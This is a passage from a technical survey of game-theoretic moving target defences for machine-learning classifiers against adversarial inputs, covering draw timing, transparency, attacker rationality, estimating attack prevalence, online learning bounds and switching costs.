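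The one-success rule can also count chance errors as successful attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) notes that its classifier, which can reject pictures, would probably reject even an unaltered picture at least once if it evaluated the picture often enough. The researchers therefore hold the noise fixed throughout a series of attacks on one picture.

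The right rule for randomising among models depends on what the attacker needs. An intruder may need to get a malicious file past a filter only once, while someone spreading malware to thousands of computers wants the same file to work nearly every time. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) measured how reliably files that had evaded detection would do so again, submitting each one 100 times. The files succeeded every time against most of the moving target defences tested, but against StratDef, which chooses strategically among varied models, they succeeded on average 95%, 53% and 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

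MTDeep, one of those other defences, did not randomise in these malware tests because its solver always chose a single model. Rashid and Such recommend defences that vary their answers, so that attackers can't rely on reusing a file. Lucas and colleagues' recommendation, which seems to contradict this, addresses a different attacker. Even if attackers succeed only 53% of the time, a defence gives poor protection against an intruder who can try again. If each file independently had that chance, at least one of three would succeed about 90% of the time.

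### When to make the draw

The defender can limit retries by drawing less often, for example by drawing a model at the start of each session and keeping it until the session ends. Resubmitting a picture during the session then gives the same answer, which also suits customers. But an attacker with copies of the models can identify the one in use from a few pictures on which they disagree, and then attack it directly. For the full digit mix, this attack brings accuracy back down to 9.7%. An attacker who can open new sessions can also keep doing so until the defender draws a weak model.

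The service could also use a secret function of the input to choose the model. It could combine the picture with a secret key, turn the result into a number that looks random, and use that number to pick a model with the right probabilities. The same picture would then always go to the same model. *ADS-C* (2026) does something similar to defend against people who copy a model by collecting its answers. It alters some answers according to a fixed seed, because an attacker could otherwise submit the same input many times and combine the responses. The drawback is that an input that gets a wrong answer will get it every time.

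*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes a defence against attackers who refine an input using the scores they get back. It rejects a randomised version because an attacker could repeat a query until both possible outputs appeared. It adds that inconsistent answers to the same input are generally undesirable.

A secret function stops the attacker from getting a new draw by resubmitting the same picture, but the attacker can get one by changing a single pixel by an invisible amount, usually without spoiling the attack. The defender could use a function that ignores small changes, but similar pictures would then go to the same model, so the attacker could submit a few variants to identify that model and build the attack for it. The key also has to stay secret, because anyone who has it can compute the draw in advance.

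| When the service draws | What the defender gains | What the defender gives up |
|---|---|---|
| For every submission | Knowing past draws doesn't help the attacker | Retries work, and customers may get inconsistent answers |
| Once per session | Consistent answers within a session | The attacker can identify the model and target it |
| By a secret function of the input | Exact retries fail, and answers are consistent | Slightly changed retries may work, and errors persist |

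None of these choices stops an attacker who can submit unlimited variants, so the defender also needs to limit or detect repeated submissions. Rashid and Such recommend combining a moving target defence with a system that looks for suspicious patterns across a user's queries. They also advise against letting users' activity determine when the defence changes. Morphence, for example, replaces its models after a certain number of queries. Rashid and Such estimated that number by submitting one file repeatedly and noting when the answer changed. An attacker who knows the number can finish the attack before the models change.

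### What transparency costs

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied a defender who may reveal only whether their model has a defence. The defender uses either a model defended against altered pictures or an ordinary one, and the attacker crafts altered pictures on a substitute model of either kind. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers generally did better when their substitute matched the defender's choice, which gives the defender a reason to keep attackers uncertain about that choice.

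The attacker's payoff is the percentage of pictures that the defender's model gets wrong. With an attack called VNI-FGSM, which repeats gradient steps and smooths their direction, the payoffs are:

| Attacker's substitute | CIFAR-10, ordinary model | CIFAR-10, defended model | ImageNet, ordinary model | ImageNet, defended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.55 | 15.68 | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 29.82 | 29.47 | 34.84 | 36.41 |

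On CIFAR-10, both players use defended models in equilibrium, and the attacker's payoff is 29.47%. Neither player would change their choice after learning the other's, so the defender loses nothing by revealing its choice.

ImageNet has no such stable pair of choices. If the attacker uses a defended substitute, the defender prefers an ordinary model, but the attacker would then switch to an ordinary substitute. In equilibrium, the defender uses an ordinary model 21.53% of the time, and the attacker's payoff is 36.07%. A defender who has to announce a choice will announce the defended model, which raises the attacker's payoff to 36.41%.

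Transparency therefore leaves the defender 0.34 points worse off here, but only because Fenaux and colleagues don't let the defender commit to a mixed strategy. Their transparent defender has to pick one kind of model and reveal it, which amounts to revealing the draw. A defender who announced the probabilities but kept the draw secret would still limit the attacker to 36.07%, since the game is zero-sum.

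A leak does much more harm if the defender doesn't know about it. If the defender kept using the 21.53% mix while the attacker learned every draw, the attacker's payoff would be about 41.1%. A defender who knows that the choice is public can avoid most of this loss by always using the defended model.

Disclosure hurts the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker can also choose among the nine attacks, the loss is 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. These effects are small, and the study is better evidence for keeping secret which model is drawn than for keeping the whole defence secret.

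The game also leaves out customers, who would prefer the ordinary models because they are more accurate on unaltered ImageNet pictures, averaging 75.78% compared with 71.66% for the defended ones. If customers are added to the VNI-FGSM game as a second type of user, the defender should use only ordinary models when attacks make up less than about 13% of inputs, and the 21.53% mix when they make up more.

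### Attackers who misjudge the odds

People often misjudge probabilities even when they know them. Roy, Chhabra and colleagues (2019), in *A Moving Target Defense against Adversarial Machine Learning*, added this to a game in which the defender announces how often each classifier will be used. Their boundedly rational attacker treats a probability $p$ as if it were

$$w(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\big(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

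When γ is 1, the attacker sees probabilities correctly. Lower values make small probabilities seem larger and large ones smaller. At γ = 0.6, the attacker treats a 5% chance as about 13% and a 90% chance as about 70%. The attacker then chooses the attack that looks best under these distorted probabilities.

Roy and colleagues report that a defender who prepares for a rational attacker usually does better against one who makes mistakes, with accuracy up to 25% higher. Their formulas don't explain this gain, although it is plausible that mistakes hurt the attacker. In their simulations, every attack reduces its target's accuracy to zero and transfers equally well to the other classifiers. The optimal mix then makes attacks on all the classifiers in use equally damaging, so it shouldn't matter which of them the attacker picks. The gain may have arisen because the simulated defender also adjusted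 to the attacker's mistakes.

The model also penalises the defender for switching classifiers. If the penalty is high enough, the best strategy is to keep the current classifier. The attacker knows which one that is, so accuracy under attack falls to zero. Randomising may therefore not help a defender who faces a high switching penalty.

A defender who exploits a weak attacker's limits usually gives up some protection against a strong one. Suppose the defender of the three digit-recognition networks believes that attackers know only the recurrent attack. The best response is to use only the CNN, which keeps 74.65% accuracy. If an attacker also has the CNN attack, accuracy drops to 11.63%, whereas the full mix would have kept 29.2%.

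If the defender is right half the time, the CNN alone averages 43.1% under attack, still well above the full mix. But those odds may worsen, because an attacker who sees the recurrent attack failing has a reason to compute the CNN attack, which is no harder, and can share it with others. The defender should tune the defence to a weak attacker only if something prevents that attacker from improving, such as a lack of access to the models.

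### Attackers who learn from past observations

Some attackers start with little knowledge and learn by watching. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, studied such attackers in a simulated power grid with 118 connection points. The attacker sends false measurements to mislead the operator about the grid's state. The operator changes the electrical properties of some lines so that false measurements based on the old settings no longer fit and can trigger an alarm.

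The simulated attacker trains a neural network on past measurements to produce false ones that look normal. Xiao and Weng compared several ways for the operator to adjust its settings. Detection fell as the attacker collected more measurements, most sharply when the operator used a standard optimisation method that chose similar settings under similar conditions. Detection held up best when the operator picked at random from five plans produced by Xiao and Weng's method.

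Picking one of the five plans at random kept detection higher than always using the plan with the best combined score for security and cost. This suggests that unpredictability can be more useful than the best single plan when the attacker is still learning. Comparing two ways of using the same plans is a fairer test of randomness than the comparison with the standard method, where the new method also started with plans that were better at exposing attacks.

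The result may not carry over to a service that draws from the same few classifiers. Xiao and Weng generate new plans for each operating condition, so old observations describe settings that may not return. With three fixed networks, the attacker learns more from each observation about a network that will be used again. The experiment is therefore better evidence for replacing models regularly than for drawing repeatedly from a fixed set. Xiao and Weng leave to future work any tests against attackers who recognise recurring configurations.

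## When the defender does not know the share of attackers or their payoffs

So far, we have assumed that the defender knows the attacker share α and every payoff in the table. In practice, the defender has to estimate both, and attackers have no incentive to make this easier.

A service usually can't tell that it has misclassified an altered picture, because it has no correct label to check its answer against and the attacker has made the change too small to see. Some attacks come to light later, for example when a forged cheque bounces, but counting only these leaves out the attacks nobody noticed.

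To estimate α, the share of attackers, the operator could pay people to label a random sample of inputs, then compare the error rate on that sample with the rate on clean test pictures. In the digit game, the full mix misclassifies 1.2% of clean digits and 70.8% of digits altered by the worst attack, so attacks on 1% of inputs would raise the error rate to 1.9%. With 1,000 labelled inputs, the operator would estimate α at 1%, give or take 1.2 points, and so couldn't rule out zero. With 10,000, the margin would shrink to 0.4 points.

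More labels don't remove the other sources of error. If customers write less neatly than the people in the test set, the mix might misread 1.9% of their digits without any attacks, and the operator would infer that 1% of inputs are attacks when none are. The calculation also assumes a fooling rate, so if the attackers' method fools the mix only 35% of the time, the operator would estimate about half of the true share.

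### When attackers choose the share

Even a perfect count would only give the share of attacks under the current defence. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, let the attacker choose how many inputs to alter, up to a maximum share $\alpha_{\max}$. The defender has an ordinary model and one hardened by adversarial training, and the attacker has one attack. If a success brings the attacker $G$, a failure loses $c$ and every attempt costs $o$, attacking pays only when the success rate is above

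$$\frac{o + c}{G + c}.$$

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate on clean pictures and 0% under attack, the hardened model is 87% and 40% accurate, and attacks are worthwhile if more than 80% succeed. When both players move simultaneously, neither "always attack" nor "never attack" is stable. If attacks are common, the defender uses only the hardened model, the success rate drops to 60%, and the attacker stops. The defender then goes back to the ordinary model, which makes attacks worthwhile again.

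In equilibrium, the defender uses each model half the time, which makes the success rate exactly 80%. The attacker alters the share of inputs at which the two models are equally good for the defender:

$$\alpha = \frac{95 - 87}{(95 - 87) + (40 - 0)} \approx 16.7\%.$$

This is the entry rule from the three-model example, where the defender used it to decide when to add a second model for a given α. Here the rule determines α itself, and it doesn't include the attacker's costs. If harsher penalties raised the break-even success rate from 80% to 90%, the attacker would still alter 16.7% of inputs and overall accuracy would stay at 79.2%, but the defender would use the ordinary model 75% of the time.

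A defender who commits first does much better. Using the ordinary model slightly less than half the time makes attacking unprofitable and raises accuracy to almost 91%. If the attacker could otherwise alter less than about 4% of inputs, however, always using the ordinary model and accepting the attacks gives higher accuracy. Once attacking is unprofitable, the traffic contains no attacks, so an operator who estimated α from it would conclude that the defence was unnecessary and remove it, and the attacks would return.

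Samsinger and colleagues doubt that mixed equilibria matter much in practice, because a small change by either player makes the other switch to a pure strategy. They also expect attacks to take so few resources and be punished so rarely that a rational attacker always alters as many inputs as possible. The share of altered inputs is then $\alpha_{\max}$, but they acknowledge that in practice neither side knows how many inputs the attacker can influence.

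Samsinger and colleagues apply the rule to published results on CIFAR-10. One adversarially trained network, with a clean accuracy of 87.3%, down from 95.2%, is worth using only if attacks make up at least 17% of inputs. For a second training method, the threshold is about 10%. One version is best between 10% and 30%, another above 30%, and two others are never best. The researchers suggest that the real share of attacks may be as low as 1%, in which case an error under attack would have to be about 20 times as harmful as an ordinary error to justify the first network.

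### A floor on clean accuracy

A defender who knows only a range for α might want to prepare for the worst value in it. Since accuracy is lower under attack than on clean inputs, the worst value is always the highest one. If the range extends to 100%, the defender ignores customers altogether.

Another option is to leave α out and decide how much clean accuracy the service must keep. The defender then maximises accuracy under the worst attack, subject to a floor $C$:

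$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{x,\,w}\quad & w\\
\text{subject to}\quad & w \le \sum_n x_n\, a_{n,u}\quad\text{for every attack } u,\\
& \sum_n x_n c_n \ge C,\\
& \sum_n x_n = 1,\qquad x_n \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

It is still a linear programme, with one more constraint than before. These are some solutions for MTDeep's ImageNet game, with the attack labels corrected:

| Floor on clean accuracy | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Accuracy under the worst attack |
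|---|---|---|---|
| 95.5 | 100% | 0 | 16.0 |
| 95.0 | 77.3% | 22.7% | 23.6 |
| 94.5 | 54.5% | 45.5% | 31.2 |

With no minimum on clean accuracy, the best mix is 41.1% accurate under attack and 91.5% accurate on clean pictures, so the defender gets more than half of the possible gain in accuracy under attack by giving up the first percentage point of clean accuracy.

The floor is closely related to α. In this part of the game, each point of clean accuracy buys 15.2 points under attack. (In linear programming, this rate is the floor's shadow price.) In the original game, the exchange is worthwhile when $15.2\,\alpha > 1-\alpha$, or when α is above 6.2%, which is the threshold found earlier for adding GoogLeNet. More generally, if the shadow price is λ, the solution is also optimal in the original game with

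$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

A defender who sets the floor at 94.5% is therefore acting as if α were 6.2%. If 6.2% seems far too high or too low, even after allowing for the harm errors do, the floor is set at the wrong level.

A floor on clean accuracy gives finer control than α. As α passes 6.2%, the best mix in the original game jumps from 95.5% clean accuracy to 94.2%, and no value of α singles out a mix in between. An operator can also measure clean accuracy before deployment and promise it to customers, but can't do either with α. But with a floor, the defender gives up the same accuracy whether or not there are any attackers. This hardly matters in the digit game, because the full mix already meets any floor up to 98.7%.

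### Errors in the payoff table

In MTDeep's game, if every accuracy in the table is within ε points of its true value, the mix the defender chooses is at most 2ε points worse than the best one. A mix's accuracy under any given attack is a weighted average of table entries, so it is off by at most ε, and so is the lowest of these averages. The chosen mix could therefore be up to ε worse than calculated from the table, and the best mix up to ε better.

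For the 12 entries in the digit table, each measured on 10,000 digits, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts ε at about 1.8 points with 95% confidence. The solved mix beats an even draw by 4.6 points, and chance could account for at most 3.5, so the data are precise enough to show that the solved mix is better. With only 20 test pictures, ε would be about 39 points, and the guarantee would be too loose to be useful.

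The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. The swapped labels in the ImageNet table made some entries wrong by as much as 21.9 points, but they led Sengupta and colleagues to choose a mix only 5.8 points worse than the best. They also led them to overestimate that mix's performance by 6.6 points.

A missing attack has no such limit, because the table contains no estimate of its effect. It might fool every model on every picture, and accuracy would then be zero regardless of the computed value.

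The guarantee also fails when the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss. In the earlier example, a penalty of 40 on attack 1 let the defender keep almost 70% accuracy by using model 1 just under 70% of the time. If the true penalty is 2 points lower, at 38, the attacker switches from attack 2 to attack 1, and accuracy falls by about 40 points, to about 30%. A defender who is unsure of the penalty should use model 1 less often, to stay further from the point where the attacker switches. Using it 65% of the time keeps accuracy at 65% as long as the penalty is above 30.

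### What the defender could learn from repeated play

A service answers many inputs, so it might learn the share of attackers or their payoffs as it goes. Researchers measure this learning by regret, the total payoff the leader loses over $T$ rounds compared with using the best fixed commitment from the start. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the leader knows each follower type's payoffs but not how common each type is. In its simplest method, the leader plays in each round whatever would have worked best against the types seen so far. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that the leader knows the followers' payoffs. Balcan and colleagues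 do assume this, but they add context, which is information that both players see before the round and that helps predict the follower's type.

In the next table, $N$ is the number of models, $K$ is the number of user types and $A$ is the number of actions each type has. The bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The bounds from Personnat and colleagues apply when there is one user per input.

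| Work | Unknown to the defender | Seen after each round | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnat and colleagues | How common each type is | Type | At most $\sqrt{\min(N, K)\,T}$ |
| Personnat and colleagues | How common each type is | Action only | At most the smaller of $K\sqrt{T}$ and $\sqrt{K^N A^{2N} N\,T}$ |
| Bollini and colleagues | Also each type's payoffs | Type and action | At most $K^2\sqrt{T}$, plus a term that grows much more slowly with $T$ |
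| Bollini and colleagues | Also each type's payoffs | Action only | Exponential in the number of bits per payoff, in the worst case |
| Balcan and colleagues | Which rule links context to type | Type | At most a constant, if the set of possible rules is simple enough |

If the defender sees the type, it loses little while learning α. MTDeep has two types, so the first bound is about $\sqrt{2T}$, or an average loss of around 1.4 points per input over 10,000 inputs, ignoring the constant. Personnat and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this bound. The number of attacks has little effect because it enters only through a logarithm.

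Learning the payoffs as well takes longer. In each stage of the method that Bollini and colleagues propose, the leader estimates how common the types are, works out how the common ones respond to different commitments, and discards commitments that are clearly worse than the best. The extra term in their bound is polynomial in $K$ and $A$ when $N$ is fixed, but exponential in $N$. An earlier result shows that some exponential dependence on $N$ is unavoidable even with one type.

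Their negative result concerns hard cases in which the leader earns something only if its commitment falls within a tiny region, and the followers' actions outside that region don't reveal where it is. With payoffs stored as 32-bit numbers, the regret is on the order of $2^{64}$. A service answering a million inputs a second would take more than half a million years to receive $2^{64}$ inputs. The result doesn't apply to MTDeep's own payoffs, because there the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, so a defender who knows its own payoff table also knows the attacker's.

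Balcan and colleagues show that the leader may not need to identify the follower's type. They construct a game in which predicting the type from the context is infeasible, yet the best strategy is obvious because the same commitment is best against all the types that are hard to tell apart. A classifier service could similarly use context to choose its strategy. If 1% of pictures from established accounts and 30% of anonymous uploads were attacks, it could use the most accurate model for the first group and randomise among models for the second.

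They also study a leader who learns from a fixed set of past examples. Halving the share of contexts on which the leader is willing to do badly roughly doubles the number of examples needed. But they assume that one of the candidate rules always predicts the type correctly, and no rule based on account history could do so if attackers can open ordinary accounts. According to Balcan and colleagues, earlier work showed that if an opponent can choose both the contexts and the types freely, regret can grow in proportion to $T$, so the leader's average regret per round need not shrink towards zero.

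#### Whether a service gets this feedback

A classifier service receives only a picture and sees neither the sender's type nor their action. In MTDeep's game, knowing that a picture was altered would reveal that it came from an attacker, because customers can only send unaltered pictures. A photo service may never find out which pictures were altered, whereas a bank may eventually learn which cheques were forged. Late labels would mainly slow the learning. Labels that arrive only for successful attacks are worse, because the service would undercount the attacks its best models stop.

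The bounds in Personnat et al. and Bollini et al. also assume that types arrive at random from a fixed distribution and that each follower considers only the current round. An attacker who can wait does better by sending nothing while the service is learning, letting the estimate of α fall, and attacking once the service has stopped randomising. Treating everyone who *might* attack as the adversarial type would keep the distribution fixed, but the service would then have to recognise attackers who chose to do nothing.

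### Switching costs and games with several states

Sengupta and Kambhampati account for switching costs using games with several states, called Bayesian Stackelberg Markov games. These games have a different learning method, and they discount later payoffs by a factor of β per step.

Their method, Bayesian Strong Stackelberg Q-learning, keeps a running estimate $Q(s,n,u)$ of the defender's long-run payoff from using configuration $n$ against attack $u$ in state $s$. After each move, it updates the estimate:

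$$Q(s,n,u) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\eta)\,Q(s,n,u) + \eta\,\big[r + \beta V(s')\big].$$

Here $r$ is the payoff just received, including any switching cost, $s'$ is the next state, and η sets how far each observation moves the estimate. $V(s')$ is the defender's payoff from solving the Bayesian Stackelberg game in that state using the current estimates. Each attacker type has a similar table.

Real attacks are too rare to learn from this way, so the defender trains against simulated attackers. The method can therefore find good probabilities when nobody has specified the switching costs in advance, but it can't discover attacks that aren't in the simulator.

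Sengupta and Kambhampati tested the new method on the web application with four configurations, against three types of simulated attacker with 269, 34 and 48 attacks. The learned strategy beat choosing uniformly at random in all four states. It also beat the earlier computed mix, which ignores the current state, in the only two states that mix visits. A learner that did not model the attacker's response did equally well in two states but worse in the others. In one of those, it did worse than choosing at random because it kept moving to whichever configuration looked best and the attacker kept adapting. The new method's advantage was smaller in a second test, on placing intrusion detectors in a cloud network.

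The simulator estimates switching costs from how different two configurations are, not from measured delays. The convergence proof also has a gap. It treats the attacker's value as a maximum over the defender's strategies, although the defender chooses the strategy that is best for itself.

A classifier service can avoid that problem. If the state is the model currently loaded, the attack has no effect on the next state, and switching costs don't depend on the attack either. The players' interests therefore remain opposed in the sense that matters. Writing $\ell_{s,n}$ for the cost of switching from model $s$ to model $n$, and $b_{n,u}$ for the combined payoff as before, the defender's value satisfies

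$$V(s) = \max_x\,\min_u\,\sum_n x_n\big[b_{n,u} - \ell_{s,n} + \beta V(n)\big].$$

The defender can start with any guess for $V$, solve one linear programme per state, and repeat until the values settle. (This is derived here from the form of the payoffs.)

In the original two-model game, suppose both models are perfect on clean pictures. Choosing either model with equal probability saves half of the attacked pictures, which gains 50α points per input, but it also switches models half the time, which loses $\ell/2$ points per input. If the attacker knows which model is loaded, the defender should therefore randomise only when $\ell < 100\alpha$. When 10% of inputs are attacks, this means the penalty for a switch must be less than a tenth of the points for a correct answer.

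Loading time can easily exceed that on a device with room for only one model. When every draw is independent, the share of inputs that require a switch is

$$1 - \sum_n x_n^2,$$

which is half for an even draw between two models, 48% for the full digit mix and 83% for an even draw among six. If a model takes two seconds to load and 0.02 seconds to answer, an even draw between two models adds a full second to the average response.

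A service that can let inputs wait can load models less often. It can draw a model for each of 100 waiting pictures, then process all the pictures assigned to one model before loading the other. This needs at most two loads instead of about 50, and every draw is still independent.

Services that keep all their models in memory, or run each on its own device as EI-MTD does, avoid this overhead and can use the same sampling probabilities for every input.
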